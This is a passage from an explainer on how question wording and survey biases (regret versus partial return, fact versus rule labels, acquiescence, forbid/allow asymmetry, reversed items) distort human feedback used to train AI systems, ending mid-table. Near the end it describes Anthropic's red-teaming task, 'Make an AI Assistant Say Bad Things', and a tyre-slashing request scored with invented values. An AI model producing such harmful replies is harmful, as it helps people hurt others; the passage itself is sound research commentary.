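regret = V(start) − [points earned on the path + V(end)]

where V is the highest score still obtainable from a square.

If the destination is six moves away and the road is plain, the best possible score is 45, because the first five moves lose a point each and arriving earns 50. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, earning −2. Path B goes three moves towards the destination, earning −3. A is better by partial return. But the van on path A is then nine moves away and can finish with 40 at most, while the van on path B can still finish with 45. A has a regret of 5 and B a regret of 0, so B is better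 by regret.

The learning algorithm has no access to the standard people used, so its designers have to assume one, called a *preference model*. They usually assume partial return and convert it into a probability with the same logistic formula as in the Bradley–Terry model. If A leads by one point in partial return, the formula gives it a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Under regret, A trails by five points and its chance is below 1%. If people judge by regret, an algorithm built on partial return will misinterpret their answers and might infer that they like driving away from the destination.

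Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the question alone could steer people towards one standard. They proposed several candidate questions, voted on them, and randomly assigned each participant to one of three:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (the neutral control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (meant to bring out partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (meant to bring out regret)

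Nine people answered each question, each for 50 pairs of paths. Of the 60 participants, 33 failed comprehension or attention checks, and the researchers discarded their answers.

In a follow-up, the game included tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, so a driver could take a sensible gamble and still land on a sheep. This added a third standard for judging a path, *change in expected return*, which takes into account where the van ended up as well as what it earned. To get people to use this standard, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked ten of them "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Ten others got the decision-making question, and another ten got the control.

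They also trained groups of ten people to calculate either partial return or regret, and had them practise choosing by it and gave them feedback. In another version of the experiment, people learned the standard in the driving game and then gave their preferences in a space game with different scoring. The next table shows how often each standard correctly predicted people's choices.

| Method | Intended standard | Control group | Steered group | Significant? |
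|---|---|---|---|---|
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
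| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |

Only one of the four attempts to steer people through the wording of the question had a significant effect in the intended direction. The "immediate outcomes" wording moved choices towards partial return. The "better decision-making" wording had no clear effect, perhaps because people asked the neutral question already leaned towards regret. With tunnels, the "start with" question significantly shifted answers on a second measure, which scores how probable the choices are under each standard, but the shift was towards regret instead of the standard the question was written for. The team had thought carefully about what its questions would do but still could not reliably predict their effects.

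These results deserve more caution than the significance tests suggest, because the tests compare hundreds of individual choices made by only nine or ten people per question. As with the clustered labels in the experiment by Kern and colleagues, a couple of unusual participants could produce much of a difference. Reward functions fitted to answers to the reworded questions also led to near-optimal driving more often in the game without tunnels, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

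Training had larger effects than rewording, at least in the original game, where training raised agreement with partial return by 22 points and the new question raised it by 10. But the trained groups also got new questions, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so some of their gain may have come from the wording. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught. People trained on partial return, whose rule was that the better path is the one with the higher score so far, averaged 4.2. Those trained on regret averaged 6.3. Training can therefore get people to apply a standard they only half accept. This is useful to an engineer who needs answers of a known kind, but such answers are weak evidence of how people want the van to drive.

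None of this feedback was on language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between these preference models effectively disappear when a reply is treated as a single step, as it is in most chatbot training. They expect the approach to matter more for AI systems that carry out long sequences of actions. The researchers could also check which standard people had followed because the game has a known score for every path, but there is no comparable score for a reply to someone whose father has just died.

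### Facts and broken rules

Suppose a forum bans obscene comments, and its owners want a classifier to enforce the ban. They could ask annotators whether each comment contains obscene language and count every "yes" as a violation. They could also show annotators the ban and ask whether each comment breaks it. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the two procedures give different results, although logically they should give the same result.

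The researchers wrote four fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features. The meal policy, for instance, ruled out meals with high sugar content, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people saw each item without the code and marked which of the three features were present, and software recorded a violation if they marked any of them. Twenty others read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons by marking the same features.

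People who judged the rule directly found fewer violations in all four settings. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. The gap was larger where people disagreed about the facts. For meals, the two procedures gave significantly different results on 37.8% of all images, and on 63.3% of images where at least a fifth of the annotators had dissented on the facts. These percentages would probably be lower in ordinary material, because the researchers picked items that arguably had at least one prohibited feature.

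The method of combining answers might explain some of this. If an annotator has a 5% chance of wrongly marking each of three absent features as present, the software will record a false violation about 14% of the time. But this can't explain all of it, because for 11 of the 12 individual features, people were also less likely to say the feature was present when they were judging a rule.

Missing context might also have mattered, since what counts as "high skin exposure" can differ between a beach and an office. Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, but did not show them the rule. This group's answers still differed significantly from those of people who judged violations. In two further checks on part of the data, asking about compliance with the rule instead of violation had no significant effect, and neither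 did changing whether people gave the verdict or the supporting facts first.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. An annotator who wrongly says a skirt breaks the rules has accused its wearer, which is more serious than wrongly calling the skirt short. This interpretation fits the results, though the experiment did not measure how harmful annotators thought their mistakes would be.

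The difference carried over to trained models. Image and text classifiers trained on the factual labels predicted people's verdicts less accurately than classifiers trained on verdicts, and they wrongly reported more violations. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching a small language model to verdict labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model improved it by 2.1%. However, the results for comments, the setting closest to chatbot moderation, varied a good deal between training runs, and comments showed one of the smaller gaps between the two kinds of label.

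### Telling people that they are training an AI

Annotators usually know what their answers are for, and this can affect their choices even when the question stays the same. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants played 24 rounds as the second player, with offers of $1 to $6, and received a bonus of 5% of what they had won in one randomly chosen round.

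In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. In each round they saw the words "Offer used to train AI". The 103 people in the control group saw no such message. Those training the AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did, but were no more likely to reject higher ones. They might have rejected low offers to earn more later, since an AI that had learned to make fair offers would pay them more in the next session.

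A second experiment tested that explanation. One group trained an AI that they would meet, another trained an AI that only other people would meet, and a control group did not train an AI. Both training groups rejected more low offers than the control group, and their rejection rates did not differ significantly. They also rejected somewhat more of the higher offers, which had not happened in the first experiment. Treiman and colleagues concluded that people will give up money to make an AI fair to others.

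Participants sacrificed little, because rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents. Only the training groups saw a picture of a webcam on the screen, so a feeling of being watched may have influenced their choices. Nobody told participants how the AI would learn from those choices. Someone who rejected a low offer may have believed that this would teach the AI to make better offers, when it could equally have taught the AI to reject them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) nevertheless reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to instil habits in an AI. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

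The ultimatum game is very different from rating chatbot replies, and players' choices cost them money. But the result weakens the assumption that an annotator's answer shows what that person would choose in everyday life, because the annotator may be choosing the answer they want to teach the AI.

### "More helpful", "prefer" and "should give"

Three natural ways to ask for a pairwise comparison are "Which reply is more helpful?", "Which reply do you prefer?" and "Which reply should an assistant give?" These questions are not equivalent, because a consistent person can have good reasons to answer them differently, but they look similar enough that a developer could store the answers in the same column of a dataset.

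Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cutting message to end a friendship. Reply A is a sharp, funny message. Reply B is a calmer draft with a suggestion to wait until morning. An annotator could find A more helpful because it does what the user asked, and could also prefer it for the jokes. They might still think an assistant used by millions of people should give B.

"More helpful" focuses annotators on one user's purpose, but doesn't specify whether that means the user's request or their longer-term interests. "Prefer" lets each annotator apply any standard, including taste. In the driving game, the neutral question used "prefer", yet the answers still followed one standard more closely than the other. "Should give" prompts annotators to think of a rule and to consider people outside the conversation, such as the friend.

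The experiments on driving, rules and bargaining give only indirect evidence about these three wordings, but they make it plausible that the answers would differ. Balagopalan and colleagues' results suggest that a question about what an assistant should do will get different answers from a question about the qualities of a reply, even if the rule depends entirely on those qualities. Treiman and colleagues' work suggests that once annotators know they are training a system, they may answer a "prefer" question more as if it were a "should" question.

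A vague question can also mix what annotators like with what they think an assistant should do. Suppose 70% of annotators like reply A more than reply B, but only 40% think an assistant should give A. A developer asks which reply is "better", and half of the annotators choose the one they like more while the other half choose the one they think an assistant should give. If the two halves are otherwise alike, A will win 55% of the votes. The developer will record a slight preference for A, although most annotators think an assistant should give B.

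Asking "should" outright would avoid that mixture, but it would give annotators a larger role, because they would be choosing for strangers. Balagopalan and colleagues expect such judgements to vary between groups, cultures and periods, so the choice of annotators matters more.

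## The tendency to agree with statements

To find out what an assistant should do, a developer can ask people to choose between alternatives or ask whether they agree with a statement, such as "An assistant should correct false claims". Some people agree with such statements whatever the content. Survey researchers call this *acquiescence*, or yea-saying, and it also affects questions answered with "yes" or "no" or with "true" or "false". Unlike the gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", which came from what the words suggested to people, acquiescence comes from the form of the question, so a more neutral synonym will not remove it.

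### Why people agree

More than a hundred studies have found acquiescence, according to *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005). The paper describes three explanations, each with some evidence behind it. One is politeness, since some people dislike friction and find agreeing more pleasant than contradicting. If this is a lasting part of their personality, acquiescence is a stable response style, and the same people should show it on every topic.

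Respondents may also agree out of deference, because they assume that the researcher believes the statement and knows better. This should happen more when the researcher is in the room or on the telephone, and Pew Research Center does report stronger acquiescence in interviews than in questionnaires people fill in alone. Annotators usually work alone at a screen, which should make deference less common, but those who hope for more work have a reason to defer to whoever wrote the task.

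The remaining explanation is that people who test a claim tend to look first for reasons it might be true, so those who stop early, as satisficers do, find only reasons to agree. The statement "A chatbot should warn users about medical risks" brings to mind someone who needed a warning. With more thought, a respondent might also remember being irritated by warnings on every answer. This fits Zaller and Feldman's theory that people answer from whatever considerations are salient. An acquiescent answer can therefore be sincere but reflect only part of what the person thinks.

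People might also agree with statements mostly when they have no opinion. Saris and colleagues point out that a different question format would not then reveal their views, because they have none. It might only scatter their answers across the options, as Converse thought people without opinions did.

### From a few points to more than forty

In a well-known 1974 experiment, the General Social Survey asked a random half of respondents whether they agreed that "most men are better suited emotionally for politics than are most women". The other half chose among three answers: men are better suited, women are better suited, or both are equally suited. The survey repeated the experiment in 1982, and Schuman and Scott (1988) compared the results in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*. The table shows the share who said men were better suited.

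| Years of schooling | 1974, agree/disagree | 1974, choice | 1982, agree/disagree | 1982, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 11 | 56.6% | 33.3% | 54.5% | 32.7% |
| 12 | 44.5% | 37.5% | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| 13 or more | 38.7% | 28.1% | 24.3% | 19.9% |
| Everyone | 47.0% | 33.1% | 37.7% | 24.4% |

The agree/disagree form raised the figure by 14 points in 1974 and 13 points in 1982. Among people with the least schooling, it raised the figure by over 20 points both times. The difference between education groups was significant in 1982, but only borderline significant in 1974 and weaker still in later telephone surveys.

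Acquiescence may not explain the whole gap. The choice form mentioned that men and women might be equally suited, while people who heard only the statement had to think of that themselves. Both forms showed a fall of about 9 points over the eight years, so a pollster who used either one throughout would have measured the change correctly, even if the level was wrong. Schuman and Scott caution that this is not guaranteed for every kind of wording effect.

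Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who first reported the 1974 result, called their chapter "The Acquiescence Quagmire". According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), they found the effect much less clear-cut than they had expected. One difficulty was that earlier researchers had relied on pairs of statements that were not true opposites. In a 1960 study, one statement was that it was hardly fair to bring children into the world, and the other was that children had a wonderful future to look forward to. Schuman and Presser noted that a sensible person could reject both.

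Hill and Roberts mostly avoided this problem in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025) by adding or removing the word "not". They put 53 questions about rumours, conspiracies and political facts to people in the United States and China. Each person saw either the original statement or its negation, chosen at random. For example, some judged whether Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others whether he had not. Without acquiescence, the share who accept a statement should equal the share who reject its negation.

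On all but one question, more people accepted the statement than rejected its negation. For instance, 64% accepted that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016, but 22% rejected the statement that he had not. The effect also appeared on a question about how people ought to behave, which is closer to a proposed rule for an AI system. On that question, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed that they "need not" accept one. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the effect on factual questions. The effect also did not shrink when Hill and Roberts kept only the 35 questions with an unambiguous negation.

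The effect was small on the American question about whether China had created the coronavirus as a weapon, but in China it was 43 points on the question about whether Barack Obama was born abroad. Gaps were generally larger in China, which Hill and Roberts suggest may be because many of the rumours were American and therefore unfamiliar there. If so, the difference between the countries may reflect the questions more than national habits of agreement.

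### People who say yes to get paid

Hill and Roberts originally reported that less educated people acquiesced more, which matched decades of earlier work. But the survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, a code for "none of the above", and the analysis treated this as a real level of education. Once Hill and Roberts corrected the error, more educated people appeared to acquiesce more.

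Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, who had found the error, suspected that the respondents were the problem. For *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (2026), they repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people from the platform Hill and Roberts had used for their 2020 American survey, and with 3,036 from a panel with a better record of quality. The average gap between the two versions was 14.7 points in the original data, 11.7 in the new sample from the same platform, and 4.9 on the better panel, where it was unrelated to education.

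On the original platform, the effect was again largest among people who said they had postgraduate degrees. Cruz and colleagues concluded that some of them were careless or dishonest, claiming a rare qualification and then agreeing with whatever they saw. The pattern was weaker but persisted among those who passed every attention check.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a Pew survey of 11,114 people recruited through methods such as online advertising. Of these, 7% answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. Such questions often ask about uncommon characteristics, so hardly anyone answering truthfully would say yes that many times. The survey also included trap questions, such as whether respondents had visited the International Space Station, and one in ten said they had. When Mercer removed everyone who had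 said yes to any of four traps, the share answering yes to at least 10 of the 15 questions fell from 7% to 1%. In a similar Pew study from 2023, the share was 8% among people recruited online and 1% to 2% in panels recruited by random sampling.

Some of these yes-sayers want to finish quickly, and others hope to qualify for surveys that pay people with particular characteristics, so their answers don't necessarily reflect politeness or deference. Claiming to have travelled into space is also different from agreeing too readily with an opinion. Still, the results suggest that much of the acquiescence in cheap online data comes from a minority of bad respondents, and that careful recruitment can make the effect fairly small.

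Annotators are also paid, but developers can often check their work. Eckman and colleagues note that language-labelling projects commonly admit only people who pass a quiz or do well on test items with known labels. Such checks should catch habitual yes-sayers if the correct answer to enough test items is "no". They are less useful for matters of opinion, which have no known answer.

Acquiescence can also distort comparisons between groups. In 1960 a major study of American voters warned that less educated people could seem more authoritarian simply because they agreed more often with statements meant to measure authoritarianism. According to *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, it is less clear how much acquiescence generally weakens the connection between an answer and what it should predict.

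### Recovering support from opposite statements

A simple model shows how acquiescence changes a percentage. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents agrees with anything and that everyone else answers according to their views. If true support for a proposal is *t*, the observed rate of agreement is

p = a + (1 − a)t

If 82% of people truly support the statement "An AI system should correct a user who says something false", and 20% of people agree with any statement, observed agreement would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.856, or 85.6%. That is less than 4 points too high, because most of the people who agree with anything would have agreed with this statement anyway. The error is much larger for unpopular proposals. One with 10% support would appear to have 28%.

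Nobody can work out *a* from the 85.6% alone. But the organisers can give an exact opposite of the statement to a random half of their respondents. The acquiescers will agree with that too, as will everyone who sincerely rejects the original, so agreement with the opposite is

q = a + (1 − a)(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.344

When the two equations are added together, *t* drops out and p + q = 1 + a. The organisers can therefore calculate

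a = p + q − 1 = 0.856 + 0.344 − 1 = 0.2

t = (p − a)/(1 − a) = 0.656/0.8 = 0.82

Without acquiescence, the two rates would add up to 100%, but here they add up to 120%. With 500 people answering each version, the 95% interval for *a* would run from about 15% to 25%.

A value of 20% for *a* is high but not absurd. If the choice form in the General Social Survey measured true support, *a* was about 21% in 1974 and 18% in 1982. Those figures are too high if mentioning equality changed some people's answers. The better online panel used by Cruz and colleagues implies a value of about 5%.

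Exact opposites are hard to write, particularly for rules. "An AI system should not correct a user who says something false" looks like the opposite of the original statement, but someone who thinks the system may either correct the user or not can reject both. If a fifth of respondents acquiesce and agree with both statements, and a quarter of the rest reject both, the two agreement rates will add up to 100%, and the organisers will wrongly conclude that nobody acquiesced. People can also reject a statement because it is too weak. Saris and colleagues imagine a man who loves his wife and therefore disagrees with the statement that he likes her.

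The model also assumes that people acquiesce equally on both versions, though negative statements are harder to process. In a 1961 experiment cited by Saris and colleagues, people made errors on 35% of true/false statements containing "not", such as "6 is not an even number", and on 2% of affirmative ones. If such confusion made 30% of people acquiesce on the negative version and only 10% on the positive one, the formula would estimate support at 78% when the true figure was 82%. Hill and Roberts make a similar assumption in their correction, acknowledge that it is untested, and advise researchers to also report the two versions separately.

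Their correction averages the share who accept the statement and the share who reject its opposite, which here gives (85.6% + 65.6%)/2, or 75.6%. The formula above gives 82% from the same answers. The results differ because the methods depend on different assumptions about what acquiescers really think. Averaging treats them as evenly divided, while the formula treats them as supporting the proposal at the same rate as everyone else. The data cannot show which is right, since acquiescers answer the same way whatever they think. If they have no opinion, the 82% figure describes only people who have one.

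A habit of rejecting every statement can hide acquiescence. Let p and q be the shares of people who agree with a statement and with its opposite. If some people reject both, p + q − 1 measures the share of yea-sayers minus the share of nay-sayers, which can be negative. Hill and Roberts found a gap of −12.5 points for one question, about the September 11 attacks. The gap could also be negative if the two statements are not exact opposites.

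The calculation must also change if people can pass. Suppose that 10% pass on either version, 20% agree with anything and the other 70% answer sincerely. If 77.4% then agree with the statement and 32.6% with its opposite, p + q − 1 gives 10%, half the true figure. Subtracting the 57.4% who *disagree* with the opposite from the 77.4% who agree with the statement gives the correct 20%. Organisers who offer a "pass" button should therefore use this difference and check that about as many people pass on each version.

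Even a good estimate of *a* applies only to the question and respondents it came from. Hill and Roberts found gaps ranging from almost nothing to over 40 points, so an organiser cannot measure acquiescence on one proposal and subtract the same amount from all the others.

### Which kinds of AI feedback are exposed

Asking annotators to choose the better of two replies largely avoids acquiescence, because there is no statement to agree with and a polite or deferential annotator cannot tell which choice would please the developer. Mercer notes that inattentive people in online surveys tend to pick options near the top, and a lazy annotator might likewise favour whichever reply comes first. If software randomises the order, this habit adds noise but does not systematically favour either reply. Asking annotators whether they agree that "Reply A is better than reply B" would bring acquiescence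 back.

The tendency to agree can bias a yes/no check, and the direction of the error depends on how the question is worded. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, one annotator judges each reply, and 10% of annotators say yes to everything while the rest are always right. Asked "Is this response safe?", the annotators will flag 45 of the unsafe replies and miss 5. Asked "Is this response unsafe?", they will catch all 50 but also flag 95 harmless replies, so about two-thirds of the flags will be wrong. The second wording may still be better if missing an unsafe reply is much worse than blocking a harmless one.

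Adding annotators would reduce these errors, although it would not correct a percentage. With three people per reply and a majority vote, the number of harmless replies flagged would fall from 95 to about 27, because the other two annotators can outvote a single yea-sayer. This assumes that yea-sayers are spread randomly across the replies. If people mostly acquiesce on long or confusing replies, several annotators will tend to acquiesce on the same reply, and the vote will correct fewer errors.

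*Pre-labelling*, in which software suggests a label and the annotator confirms or corrects it, is also vulnerable to acquiescence. It saves time, but Eckman and colleagues warn that annotators may let errors through because of anchoring, the pull of a starting value, and excessive trust in automation. Acquiescence would produce the same result, particularly since confirming a label takes one click and correcting it takes more.

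Task design can also push people towards "no". Eckman and colleagues describe *motivated misreporting*, in which survey respondents learn that "yes" brings follow-up questions and start answering "no" to avoid them. An annotator who has to fill in a form about every reply marked unsafe has a similar incentive to mark replies safe. This could cancel out acquiescence on the question "Is this response unsafe?" but would add to it on "Is this response safe?"

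There is little direct evidence of acquiescence in annotation. Eckman and colleagues suggest that it may affect yes/no labels and tired annotators, but they do not measure it. They also cite a hate speech experiment by Kern and colleagues, in which annotators marked more tweets as hateful or offensive when the two questions appeared on separate screens, a layout Eckman and colleagues liken to a series of yes/no questions. They regard the resulting labels as better data, because separate questions make people consider each label, and models trained on these labels also performed better. But a tendency to say yes would also raise the rates, and comparing the layouts alone cannot separate the two causes.

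Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments on rule-breaking come closer to a test. They compared asking about compliance with asking about violation and found no significant difference. Acquiescence should have led people to report more violations when asked about violation, and under the simple model the gap between the two questions would equal *a*. Acquiescence was therefore probably not large in that task, although a limited check could easily miss an effect of a few points.

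Public votes in which people agree or disagree with proposed rules use the format that survey researchers have studied most. If 20% of voters agree with anything, a rule needs the support of only half of the remaining voters to reach 60% agreement. Ranking the rules by agreement would be safer than using a fixed threshold only if acquiescence is about equally common on all of them. Hill and Roberts' results make that doubtful, especially when only some rules concern familiar matters.

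## Positive and negative versions of the same question

In 1941 the survey researcher Donald Rugg published a split-ballot experiment on free speech. He asked half of his respondents whether they would "forbid" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether they would "allow" them. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reports that 54% of the first group would forbid the speeches, while 75% of the second would not allow them. The two answers seem to mean the same thing, yet opposition was 21 points higher when the question used "allow".

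In Rugg's experiment, 54% of people agreed to forbid and 25% agreed to allow, a total of 79%. Acquiescence would push that total above 100%, so it cannot explain the gap. If Rugg had put both proposals to the same people, at least a fifth would have rejected both.

### Harsh verbs and people in the middle

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later repeated the comparison on several topics and found the gap on some but not others. They suggested that people are reluctant to endorse "forbid" because it sounds harsh, and may oppose "allow" because it can sound like encouraging bad behaviour.

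In *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986), Hippler and Schwarz argued that the gap comes from indifferent people, who support neither a ban nor permission. The paper reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults. Holleman and colleagues cite one study in which the gap disappeared once the researchers left out respondents who called themselves indifferent.

The two explanations can both be true. Suppose people's views of the speeches range from −10 to +10. If "forbid" is a strong word, only people below −3 might agree to forbid the speeches, and if "allow" sounds like approval, only people above +3 might agree to allow them. Everyone in between would reject both. Harsher verbs would widen this middle range, and a topic that leaves more people indifferent would put more of them in it.

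Whether people who reject both "forbid" and "allow" contradict themselves depends on what they take "allow" to mean. *I Don't Know. The Effect of Question Polarity on No-opinion Answers* (Kamoen, Van de Pol and colleagues, 2018) quotes Holleman's analysis of the verbs, which found that "forbid" always means putting up a barrier, while "allow" can mean either removing a barrier or merely not putting one up. Someone who wants the government to stay out of the matter can consistently reject both "forbid" and "allow" if "allow" means removing a barrier. Rejecting both is inconsistent if "allow" only means not putting one up.

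Holleman also pooled the forbid/allow experiments conducted since 1940 in a meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999). The asymmetry held across questions and experiments and was fairly large on average, but its size varied enormously. People who write rules for AI can therefore expect "forbid" to get less support than "not allow" on average, but they cannot apply the gap from one topic to another.

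### Voting advice in Utrecht

Voting advice applications are websites where people rate how much they agree with political statements and then see which parties share their views. The statements resemble proposed rules for AI because both are about what somebody should or should not do.

Before Utrecht's city elections in 2014, Holleman and colleagues randomly assigned visitors to versions of such a site that varied the polarity of 16 of its 30 statements. For six of these statements, the negative version used an *implicit negative*, a word such as "ban" or "abolish" that is negative in meaning but contains no "not". For example, one version said the most polluting cars should be allowed in the city centre, and the other said they should be banned from it. The other ten used an *explicit negative*, as in "can cut down" and "cannot cut down" on social work. The analysis covered 31,112 users,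 who answered on a five-point scale.

Holleman and colleagues scored the answers so that higher numbers meant a more favourable view of the subject, such as cars in the centre. As in Rugg's experiment, negative wording made people look more favourable, but only slightly. The average rose from 3.03 to 3.08 with implicit negatives, equivalent to one user in twenty moving up one point, and from 2.98 to 3.00 with explicit ones. Both differences were statistically significant, as expected with so many users. The researchers suggest that the effects were smaller than in ordinary surveys because people who want voting advice think harder about their answers, and because a five-point scale offers more choices than "yes" or "no".

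A small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. Holleman and colleagues estimate that the effect lies between −0.59 and +0.69 points for 80% of statements with implicit negatives. However, this range seems to reflect differences in how popular the statements are, because their statistical model has a term for each statement's popularity but none for its response to rewording. Effects on single statements may well have varied, as they did in the meta-analysis, but this calculation cannot show by how much.

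The effect was concentrated among users with little education and little interest in politics. For implicit negatives, it was about 0.15 points in the least politically sophisticated group, three times the average, and close to zero in the most sophisticated. Education did not consistently reduce the wording effect on the American questions about government spending, perhaps because the phrases in those questions suggested different things even to careful readers, whereas "allow" and "ban" leave them less room to answer differently.

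Kamoen and colleagues used the same experiment to see whether negative wording led more people to choose "no opinion". Explicit negatives such as "not" raised the share from 5.8% to 6.1%, but implicit negatives such as "ban" or "abolish" lowered it from 4.6% to 4.1%. The cause is unclear because the implicit negatives always proposed a change, while the explicit ones always described the current situation. People may find it easier to have an opinion about a change. The same could happen when organisers ask the public whether AI systems should "stop" or "continue" doing something.

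### Opposites with a gap between them

Survey researchers call a statement that points in the other direction from the rest of a questionnaire a *reversed item*. They often assume that agreeing with it is the same as disagreeing with the original. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, explain why this is often wrong. "Alive" and "dead" are *contradictory*, since one of them must apply to any animal. "Tall" and "short" are only *contrary*, since nobody is both but many people are neither. Elek and colleagues illustrate this with the answers that people of different heights could sensibly give:

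| Statement | Tall person | Person of average height | Short person |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am tall" | Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| "I am short" | Disagrees | Disagrees | Agrees |
| "I am not tall" | Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| "I am not short" | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |

"Helpful" and "harmful" are contraries, which means that both can be false, just as a person of average height is neither tall nor short. An annotator can correctly reject both labels for a chatbot that answers "Hello" with "Hello". "Complies with the rule" and "breaks the rule" are closer to contradictories, where exactly one must be true. This may be why Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference when they asked annotators about compliance instead of violation.

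Adding "not" doesn't always produce a clean opposite. Elek and colleagues note that people who hear "I am not big" tend to infer "I am small", but those who hear "I am not small" do not infer "I am big". If the same holds for chatbot replies, annotators could take "not helpful" as a criticism and "not unhelpful" as faint praise. Elek and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests mainly on linguistic theory and still needs testing on questionnaires.

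Negations also cause mistakes. Kamoen and colleagues point out that people who answer quickly can miss the "not", and that "no" is an ambiguous answer to a negative question. If the question is "Should the assistant not give medical advice?", the software would record the same "no" from an annotator who means that it should not and from one who rejects the restriction.

### How wording can create a false dimension

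Some researchers mix positive and negative items to catch careless respondents. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, tested this on 700 patients with bowel disease who had filled in a questionnaire with ten items about fatigue and ten about fitness. If reversal worked, they expected near-opposites to correlate most strongly. But answers to "I can concentrate well" correlated at 0.78 with another positive item, about keeping one's thoughts on a task, and at only 0.67 with its near-opposite, "It takes a lot of effort to concentrate on things". In other comparisons, near-opposites did not consistently correlate more strongly. They concluded that reversed items had not prevented careless or acquiescent answers and had added confusion.

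Some of the answers the study counted as suspicious may have been sensible. It flagged 31 patients (4.4%) for their answers to "Physically I feel only able to do a little" and "Physically I can take on a lot". Its table of answers shows that only nine of these patients leaned towards "yes" on both. The other 22 leaned towards "no" on both, which is a reasonable answer from someone who can do a moderate amount.

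Whatever its source, such a pattern can mislead a *factor analysis*, a statistical method that looks for a small number of underlying qualities, or factors, that would explain why answers go together. Suppose that every answer, after the researcher has flipped the scores of the negative items, is the sum of three independent parts:

answer = quality + direction + noise

Suppose that 60% of the variance in answers comes from the quality the researcher wants to measure, 15% from each person's tendency to answer all positive items or all negative items in a particular way, and 25% from noise. Two items worded in the same direction will then have a correlation of 0.75, while two worded in opposite directions will have a correlation of 0.60. A factor analysis will group the items into two clusters and produce a second factor, although the items measure only one quality.

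Work cited by van Sonderen and colleagues shows that an artificial factor can appear when just 10% of respondents answer carelessly. They also describe a questionnaire about worry, with 11 positive and 5 reversed items. One team concluded from it that worrying and not worrying were separate concepts, while another attributed the split to the wording. Elek and colleagues add that respondents in the middle can produce a second factor even if everyone answers carefully. A person of average height rejects both "tall" and "short", but under the usual model, anyone who rejects one should lean towards the other.

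A developer could make the same mistake with ratings of chatbot replies. If annotators rate replies on "clear", "accurate" and "useful", and also on "confusing", "misleading" and "evasive", an analysis may find two factors. The developer might then train one reward model for quality and another for the absence of faults, even though the wording of the items caused part of the split.

### "More helpful" and "more harmful"

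In 2022 Anthropic collected preference data with two questions, one asking for the better reply and the other for the worse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks in which annotators chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or practical help and chose the reply that was "more helpful and honest". The other task was *red-teaming*, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Its instructions were titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", and annotators chose the "more harmful" reply. The first and largest batch contained about 44,000 comparisons from the helpfulness task and 42,000 from red-teaming.

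To train a harmless assistant on the red-teaming answers, developers have to reverse them and prefer the reply that the annotator did not pick. This reversal is easy to overlook. For example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the annotators of the same data as labelling the reply that was "more helpful or harmless".

Converting "A is more harmful" into a preference for B takes two steps. The first, concluding that B is less harmful, is safe as long as the annotator judged only harm and the two replies did not tie. The second, concluding that B is better, can fail when the replies also differ in usefulness.

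Suppose a user wants to slash an ex-partner's tyres and asks how to avoid getting caught. The table lists invented usefulness and harm scores for three possible replies. Overall value is usefulness minus harm.

| Reply | Usefulness | Harm | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives instructions | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| "I can't answer that." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
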